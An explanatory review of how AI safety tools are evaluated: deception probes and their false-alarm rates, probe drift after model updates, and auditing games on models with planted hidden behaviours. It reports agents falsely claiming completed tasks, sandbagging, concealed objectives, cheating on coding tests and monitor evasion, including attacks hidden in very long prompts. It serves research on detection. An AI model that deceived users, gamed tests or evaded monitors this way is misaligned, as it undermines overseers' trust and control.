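A deception probe flags a model's answer when its score for the answer exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers the probe flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of deceptive answers it flags. These two rates are the probe's operating point. A higher threshold lowers both, so the operator gets fewer false alarms but misses more deception.

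Researchers often summarise a probe with a number that does not depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one:

AUROC = P(deceptive > honest) + ½ P(tie)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe can rank deceptive answers above most honest ones and still have no usable threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 honest answers, and every deceptive answer scores higher than 950 of them but lower than the other 50. The AUROC is 0.95. To keep the false-positive rate at 1 percent, the operator must set the threshold so that only the top ten honest answers exceed it. Every deceptive answer scores below that threshold, so the probe catches none of them. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag too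 many honest answers to be usable.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other apps, and put them under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or an order that conflicted with the user's request. A language model compared what each agent told the user with the log of what it had done. One agent used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all of them.

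The researchers trained a probe to recognise false reports like this one and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained such a report. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent of the 37 runs. It caught 56.8 percent at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, and all of them at 5 percent. With so few positive runs, each one changes the detection rate by 2.7 percentage points.

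These rates also count different things. The false-positive rate is per turn, which is one step of the agent's work, while detection is per run, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance that a harmless task raises at least one alarm in n independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten checks at 5 percent each would flag 40.1 percent of harmless tasks. Sixteen checks at 1 percent would flag 14.9 percent.

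If Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC over whole runs, the true figure in AgentDecept was probably much lower. At the 1 percent setting, the probe missed 81.1 percent of deceptive runs, and any honest run that raised an alarm scored higher than all of those. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the honest run scored higher in only 2.1 percent of pairs of one honest and one deceptive run. At most 0.021/0.811, or 2.6 percent, of honest runs can therefore have raised an alarm, so the false alarms probably clustered in a few runs.

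Gao's own tests include a more extreme failure. A probe predicted whether an agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B would follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Its AUROC was 0.92 over single attempts. At a threshold meant to give 5 percent false positives, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. It also produced no false positives, so the threshold was higher than necessary.

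Gao sets thresholds cautiously because a small sample gives little information about rare false alarms. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above 5 percent is then 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5 percent when m is 59. To get the same assurance for a 1 percent rate, the operator would need 299 examples. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 harmless tasks for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

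The probe with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at the false-positive rate a user needs. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a target false-positive rate of 10 percent it caught 81.1 percent of refusals, up from 77.8 percent, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at a 5 percent target made detection worse.

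### When the target is rare

Even a good operating point produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and a probe catches 90 percent of those at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 percent, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09 percent.

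A probe's alarms can therefore be mostly correct for one model and mostly false for another. In AgentDecept, the judge found deception in 24.8 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on which it reached a verdict, and in 1.7 percent of such runs by GPT-6 Astra. If a probe caught 57 percent of deceptive runs and flagged 5 percent of honest ones, about 79 percent of its alarms would be correct for Gemini, but only 17 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The judge found no deception in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5, so any alarm on those runs would have been false.

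A probe whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a filter. In the example with 100,000 answers, a slower and more accurate check would have to examine only the 1,089 that the probe flagged. Blocking all of those answers automatically would be much harder to justify.

### Labels as the calibration standard

Researchers calibrate a deception probe with labelled examples, much as engineers calibrate a strain gauge with a beam bent by a known amount. If 30 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are actually harmless role-play, a perfect deception detector would seem to catch only 70 percent of them, and an operator might prefer a worse detector that also flags role-play.

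Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of deception that they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labeling an answer as deceptive in this sense means making a claim about what the model believes and wants, and researchers can rarely tell from a transcript whether that claim is true.

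Misleading behaviour may be just a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending anything, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. If the dog kept whining at an owner who had plainly stopped believing it, that would suggest a habit rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

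Researchers often try to elicit deception by giving a model a role to play, but this makes it unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK counts as dishonest, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and keeping a steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it often named an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to another common test, which casts the model as a trading bot that acts on inside information and then has to account for the trade to its boss.

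An early version of another dataset asked the model a biology question and told it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. The model had to reply with a single letter, and its answer counted as deceptive if it knew the right letter but gave a wrong one. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which makes it hard to call those answers deceptive.

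A prompt can also change what the model believes. When its instructions said that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini maintained this under most questioning. It was less persistent when instructed to pretend to be Qwen, and it almost always dropped the characters from MASK as soon as someone told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suspect that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed its belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was an honest mistake.

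They assess five ways around these problems and conclude that each may help but none is enough. Researchers could look for any statement the model believes is false, since these are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still need to know what the model believes. They could also take labels from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This works when the model writes down its plan to deceive, but an unwritten plan would be labeled "honest", so researchers could not use these labels to test whether a detector catches unwritten plans.

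Training a false belief into a model does not remove the difficulty, because researchers then have to check that the model holds the belief. Studying agents at work is more promising, since an agent's actions can contradict its reports, although its motives may be just as unclear. Detectors trained on simple cases might also work on serious ones, but researchers cannot confirm this without serious cases to test them on. Smith and colleagues do not think the difficulties are insurmountable, and they recommend ruling out role-play in existing tests and studying how well a model's beliefs persist across contexts.

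Their argument does not rule out narrower claims. The judge in AgentDecept decides only whether a report misled the user, which can often be checked against a log of the agent's actions. It does not decide whether the agent meant to mislead. A probe calibrated on these labels detects misleading reports, whatever their cause. The AgentDecept probe could not have detected the agents' intentions anyway, because it used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the finished transcripts. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models under test, and any consistent mistakes it made became part of the labels used for calibration.

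### The true answer or the expected one

Labels can be correct and still fail to determine what a probe measures. One proposal for catching lies is a probe that reads the true answer from a model's activations, whatever the model says. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how such a probe can end up measuring something else. In Jayabahu's experiment, a prompt tells the model a secret, which is either 0 or 1. The model's task is to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival:

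| Who asks | True answer | Answer the task prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If researchers train the probe only on cases where the model complies by telling the truth, they use only the ally rows. The two columns are identical in those rows, so the labels cannot determine which column the probe will track when a rival asks.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game, and the model then lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a probe could still read the truth from them. A researcher who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

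For a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true one. Any pair of cases that a probe ranks correctly for one label is therefore in the wrong order for the other, and

AUROC (true answer) + AUROC (prescribed answer) = 1

The probe that scored 0.006 for the true answer therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed one. This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model. The experiment shows which of the two answers a given probe follows, and this varied across probes. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true answer.

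Testing the probe on more honest cases would not have revealed the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and, for one version, compared a probe trained on that version's ally cases with a probe carried over from another version. Both probes classified every new ally case correctly. On the same rival cases, the probe trained on that version had an AUROC of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had an AUROC of 0.986. A control task with random labels would not necessarily help either, because the misleading probe has learned a real property other than the intended one.

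Some of the improvement may be due to training set size, since the set with both kinds of case was about twice as large. The prompt also states the secret, so the better probe may have been reading a stored copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the answer by comparing two quantities, the probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it can also read an answer the model has computed. However, the models deceived less reliably in that variant, and all of these results come from one simple game with one-word answers. The remedy also needs labelled examples of deception, which is the main practical obstacle.

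### When the model changes

A calibrated threshold can fail even if the model hasn't changed. On the hidden-instruction task, Gao set thresholds to give at most 10 percent false positives, but the false positive rates on new tasks were 18.7 to 20.0 percent. If the new tasks had resembled the ones used for calibration, a rate of 18.7 percent or more would have occurred about twice in 1,000 tries.

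Developers who deploy probes, as Google has with Gemini, also update their models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of keeping the same probe after an update. They trained probes on one version of an open language model to recognise harmful prompts, set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and then used the same probe and threshold on the model's successor. They ran 18 main tests on 16 updates.

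The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, when the base version of Mistral-7B, which only continues text, was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share flagged by a probe at another layer of the same model rose from 5 to 48 percent.

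The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, and in seven others it stayed within a factor of two. In the remaining test, between two instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B, it fell to about a twentieth, and the probe caught only 36.5 percent of harmful prompts, down from 73.8 percent. This failure is easier to overlook because the operator sees only fewer alarms.

Eight of the ten large rises came from the nine tests that started with a base model and fed it raw text. Most of the other nine started with models already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the deployed models a company would update. Only three of those results changed by a factor of two or more, and in two of the three the prompt format changed as well. The Mistral result is therefore better read as a possible outcome than as a typical one.

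A probe's false-positive rate can change a lot while its ranking of prompts stays the same. If scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed, an operator who wants a 1 percent false-positive rate sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15 percent of harmless prompts exceed it.

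The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the AUROC does not change. If both groups have the same spread, an AUROC of 0.917 means that their average scores are 1.96 standard deviations apart. The shift should then raise the true-positive rate from 36 to 82 percent. Shire and Kim measured a rise from 40 to 79 percent in the Mistral test, so the update had in effect lowered the threshold.

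Such a shift multiplies the false-alarm rate most when the threshold is strict. A threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts would flag 36.5 percent after the same shift, a sevenfold rise instead of a fifteenfold one. The measured rise at that setting was about fivefold. A wider spread of scores also produces false alarms. If the standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.3 and the average stayed the same, the 1 percent threshold would be 2.33/1.3 = 1.79 new standard deviations above the average, and 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would exceed it.

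Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes, in average and in spread, explain the change in the false-positive rate. Across 63 tests at various layers, a calculation using both came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 73.0 percent using the change in average alone. Most of the rates had hardly moved, so the 22 that did are more informative. For those, using both changes succeeded in 77.3 percent of cases, and using the average alone in 40.9 percent. The calculation uses scores from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it explains a change but does not predict one.

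Other updates damage the ranking itself. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studied probes for harmful requests, personal information and other targets in two open models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of tests. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the technique. Retraining the probes on some of the updated models typically recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the models in a different form.

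Shire and Kim saw much smaller drops in AUROC after fine-tuning than Duan did. They cannot explain the difference, since the two studies differ in models, data and amount of training. An operator has to allow for both kinds of damage. A check based on AUROC can catch the kind Duan found, but none of the 18 main tests would have raised concern under Duan's criteria.

### Resetting the threshold

After a model update, an operator can reset a probe's shifted threshold using the harmless prompts that originally set it. The operator runs the stored prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1 percent of them. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is near the tenth-highest score. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts that the probe will be used on.

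In the nine tests that started with base models, resetting returned the false-positive rate, averaged over many random choices of prompts, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less exact because it depends on about ten prompts, so chance typically moves the true rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

The stored prompts can also show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the prompts' new scores. Across all the layers tested in those nine cases, this check flagged 92 percent of the probes whose rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 90 percent of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2 percent of the first group.

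Duan suggests a different repair, which also works without labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's trial, as measured by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried it, the AUROC held up but the false-positive rate often did not return to its target, so an operator who uses this repair still has to check the threshold. The false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another.

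Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not the detection rate for harmful prompts. In the Mistral test, the probe with the shifted threshold caught 79.1 percent of harmful prompts but also flagged 15 percent of harmless ones. With the reset threshold, it caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts, down from 39.6 percent before the update. On a second dataset, detection fell from 71.3 percent before the update to 62.6 percent after the reset. Resetting is like zeroing a strain gauge on an unloaded beam, which removes a false reading but does not show whether the gauge still responds fully to a load.

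To measure how much detection has changed, the operator has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the operator usually has such prompts left over from training the probe. Testing a probe for strategic deception would require the confidently labelled examples that Smith and colleagues say are missing.

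## Can the tools find a behaviour that was trained into a model on purpose?

Researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model to create what they call a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Other investigators then try to find the behaviour without being told what it is. Because the researchers who trained the model know only the behaviour, not the internals that produce it, the test can show whether a tool helps someone reach the right answer, but not whether a particular latent is correct.

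### Making a model with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. For the first, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the second, they used no demonstrations and fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents reporting that an AI called PRISM-4 behaves this way, and later told the model that it was PRISM-4.

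Many of these models admitted the behaviour as soon as they were asked, which would make the search trivial. The researchers therefore used another program to draw out admissions, edited them out of the answers, and trained the models on the edited answers. For half of the models, training also penalised the original admissions. There are 56 models in total, covering every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

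The makers then have to check that the model has the behaviour, because if it doesn't, an investigator who finds nothing is right. All 56 models showed their trained behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, and their responses disclosed it much less often after the second round of training than before it.

### Auditing games

The best-known search for a deliberately trained behaviour is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams did so by inspecting which SAE features were active, although SAEs were only one of several techniques in the game. Marks and colleagues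 also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. It makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal things the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but consistent with any true success rate between about 20 and 99 percent. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results provide little evidence about other behaviours.

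A second game involved sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. One team examined ten models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that prompting alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging ones. SAEs and probes looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have won the game.

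People cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers increasingly use AI agents as investigators. Researchers can also use a game to test a new tool. Anthropic tested *natural language autoencoders*, which use a network to turn an activation into a written description, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation leads it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, which is four to five times that of the baselines but still means the investigation failed at least 85 percent of the time.

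### What would they have found without the tool?

A success rate alone does not show that a tool helped. The relevant quantity is

uplift = success with the tool − success without it

where both investigators can ask the model the same number of questions. If one of them can also search the training data, the other must be able to as well. A team that finds a document describing the planted behaviour has no need of an SAE.

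*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed around this comparison. The researchers trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions that each contain ten pieces of information. The models used a hidden rule that depends on one to four of those pieces, such as "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70". Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation based on other information, and some learned no explanation. Every investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Some investigators also received a tool's output for those ten.

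Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add for an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output adds about the model's decisions beyond what the model's answers and explanations already reveal. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

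For models whose explanations were correct, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the other models, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which information was in the question, but the investigator needed to know which information decided the answer.

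The way a model organism is made can also weaken the comparison. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of Zhong's models that had learned to answer with a single word. Training had damaged their general ability to converse, and one example model gave no reason when asked to continue after "yes, because". Such models are harder to investigate through conversation, so an internal tool may look more useful than it would on an undamaged model.

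### A tool's output and its value to an investigator

In AuditBench, the investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in each test it gets one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. With ten guesses, the agent could succeed partly by luck, but the agent without an extra tool also gets ten. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

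| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answering from a forced opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and collects the replies. Without it, the same three techniques scored about 35 percent, no better than ordinary chat. Only the last tool in the table uses the model's internals. It adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations, and the investigator did worse with it.

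How much the internal tools helped depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents without a penalty for admitting the behaviour. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations without the penalty, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with the penalty. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

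Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools' outputs without the agent, for instance by asking a language model whether individual outputs pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but still failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed the agent latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, so it never tested for the cheating.

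Other failures occurred because the agent followed the tool's output too closely. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false admissions. Some agents hardly used their tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool without a helper, the agent never called it.

The SAE did help in a few cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the SAE. The SAE's latents for regulation and AI governance suggested topics to ask about. But the agent found it in 15 runs with each of two techniques that used a helper, so an auditor who could prompt the model freely would not have needed the SAE. A more capable investigator might make better use of all these tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents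 improve.

### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench's results varied with the training method, but its models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours. A behaviour that appears more often may be easier to find, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference in strength to test whether the training method still mattered.

They chose three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each one in OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data is public, and in Gemma 3 1B. For each quirk and model there were seven training variants. Six of them fine-tune a finished model on one of three kinds of data:

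- conversations that show the quirk
- documents that express it indirectly
- pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows the quirk

The last kind of data is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Each kind was used alone and in an equal mixture with unrelated text.

The seventh variant imitates how a quirk might enter a model during normal development. OLMo's developers had used about 378,000 pairs of answers for DPO. Szablewski and colleagues altered or added pairs so that less than 2.5 percent of the data carried the quirk, then reran the whole DPO stage.

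The researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training until the variants showed each quirk about equally often. In OLMo, the quirks appeared on roughly 30 percent of relevant prompts for the cake facts, 9 to 15 percent for Italian food and 75 to 80 percent for submarines. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared on other prompts, and that a language model reading ordinary outputs could not guess them. The main results leave out the OLMo submarine models trained on documents because the language model could guess their quirk.

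The main tests used four tools: activation steering, an activation oracle, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words an activation would favour if it came from the last layer, and the Jacobian lens adds a correction for earlier layers. The researchers applied all four tools to the difference between the altered model's activations and those of a clean reference model, using mostly unrelated text.

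The differences between variants were large. In the submarine models, the logit lens gave words related to the quirk a total probability of 0.034 at OLMo's last layer for the variant with altered DPO data, and 0.687 for the variant trained only on conversations. The second figure is about 20 times as high, although that variant mentioned submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, the order was reversed, with 0.012 for the first variant and 0.003 for the second. An auditor's conclusion about which variant's quirk was easier to read could therefore depend on which of these layers they looked at.

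No training method consistently made behaviours easiest to read across all quirks, tools and models. The variant with altered DPO data was usually among the hardest for the activation oracle and for steering, but not always for the logit lens. When the researchers replaced the submarine examples with newly generated ones and again matched the quirk's frequency, the logit lens and steering generally found less. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake facts, which the tools read poorly anyway, so the scores had less room to vary.

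The researchers then added distillation, in which a clean model learns from the outputs of one that already has the quirk. The distilled models showed the quirk about as often as the original organisms, but investigators using the activation oracle identified it in only 16.3 percent of attempts, compared with 41.1 percent on the originals. For models distilled from DPO-trained ones, the success rate was 5.6 percent. The quirk may be easier to identify in the originals because their training examples have an unnatural style that itself affects activations. A distilled model is exposed to the quirk only among its teacher's normal answers.

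SAEs produced so little signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. They set a noise threshold with a null control, scoring each model for a quirk it did not have. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models exceeded the threshold, with 6.2 percent of its active latents related to the quirk against a threshold of 5.7 percent. The SAE did better on the submarine models when the prompts were about military matters, but an auditor would already have to know the right subject to choose such prompts.

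A detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and the test model, just as the drag coefficient Eiffel measured depended partly on his wind tunnel. A new tool that identified the quirk in 25 percent of attempts on distilled models would look worse than the activation oracle if compared with the oracle's 41 percent on the original organisms, but better if compared with its 16 percent on distilled ones. Researchers have to compare tools on the same models, preferably ones made in several ways. An auditor cannot infer from either of the oracle's rates how often it would succeed on a commercial model whose faults arose in some unknown way.

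The rate also depends on having a clean reference model. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the altered model's activations alone, the 0.687 for submarines fell to about 0.00001. An auditor of a real model may have no suitable reference model whose activations they can subtract. The models in this study are small and their quirks are simple, so the sizes of these effects may differ in larger systems.

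### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Critics of model organisms object that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves unusually plain traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms from four families, including models with false beliefs and models that hide a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

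average difference = mean(fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Averaging makes a small constant change easy to see. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to every activation along a "baking" direction, while other changes along that direction vary at random from text to text by about 1. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the constant change is ten times the noise.

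One agent saw these differences translated into words and used for steering. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without them identified it for 39 percent, although it could ask ten times as many questions. The first agent got most of the exact details right for only 30 percent of the organisms.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant change is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. When they replaced the activations along this direction with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, in two of the three models tested, improved on ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. This is good evidence that success on a narrowly trained model can overstate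 what a tool would find after broader training.

One reply is that researchers can make harder organisms, for instance by mixing unrelated text into the training data. In Minder's tests, adding an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used the same proportion and got less consistent results. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. One of several differences between the studies is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the frequency of the quirk constant. In Minder's tests, mixing sometimes also weakened the false beliefs, which may explain part of the reduction in traces.

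Distillation and altered DPO data are better support for this reply, since they often made quirks harder to read without making them rarer. But a harder test is not necessarily a more natural one. Wang and colleagues propose checking directly how closely an organism resembles the original model, by comparing its knowledge, its conversation, its written reasoning and its activations. To bring the two closer together, they average their weights:

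new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

They tried this on a medical model deliberately trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, the model chose the biased answer about as often as the fully fine-tuned model (q = 1). As q fell, its medical accuracy and written reasoning came closer to the original model's, but at 0.6 and below it showed the bias too rarely to be useful as a model organism.

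More natural organisms were sometimes easier to read. Among 19 models from the Lottery study, those that kept more of the original's general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In Wang's own medical models, the Jacobian lens showed more about a racial bias when the model kept more of its medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias when the model kept more of its conversational ability. These are correlations, so they do not show that preserving a model's abilities makes a bias easier or harder to find.

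Researchers can also test the objection on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

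The researchers then asked other agents to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the tools improved the predictions across two target models and three families of predicting agent. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but this did not help either.

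Karvonen and colleagues think that planted quirks are easier to find because they often show up as an idea that is not in the prompt, such as a secret word. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, and the agent needed to know that it led to the error. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the cause to the behaviour only 0.6 percent of the time.

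This supports the objection, but the task changed as well as the origin of the behaviour. The agents had to predict the effect of an edit instead of discovering an unknown tendency, and they could read the whole conversation, which may have left little for a tool to add. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same kind of question about planted behaviours. If the tools helped there, the origin of the behaviour would be the more likely reason they failed on natural ones.

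## Have readings from these tools led to design decisions that held up?

Using an interpretability tool to find a planted behaviour shows that the tool can work in a test. Engineers expected more of wind tunnels, because they built aircraft according to the readings and then flew them. The equivalent for an interpretability tool is a reading that changes how people train, build or deploy a model. For that change to count as a reliable design decision, somebody has to check the outcome, and it should be better than simpler methods would have achieved.

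Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. A researcher finds an SAE latent that fires on flattery and uses it to pick out 2 percent of the training data. The developer retrains the model without those examples, and the share of test conversations with flattery falls from 25 to 10 percent. The reading changed a training decision, but a search for words such as "brilliant" might have found the same examples without the SAE. The drop could also be due to chance differences between training runs, so the developer should also retrain with a random 2 percent removed and compare the results. Finally, the developer should check whether real users get less flattery, since the improvement may be limited to the test conversations.

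A tool can meet this standard without explaining anything. Designers used Durand and Lesley's test results to choose propellers without a theory of why some blades were better. Tracing a failure to certain latents does not meet the standard if nobody does anything differently as a result.

### Probes that detect requests for cyberattacks

Google uses probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team developed such probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe costs far less than having a second language model check every request, because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. If that second model were as capable as Gemini, it might double the cost of the service.

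The probes worked on short prompts but failed on long ones. The researchers trained them on short requests and conversations of several turns, then tested them on prompts that hid a request in entire code repositories. The harmless versions of these long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones.

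A probe that averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt can miss an attack when the prompt is long. Suppose each token of an attack scores 9, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above 0. If 100 of a prompt's 200 tokens belong to the attack, the average is 4 and the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999 and the probe misses the attack.

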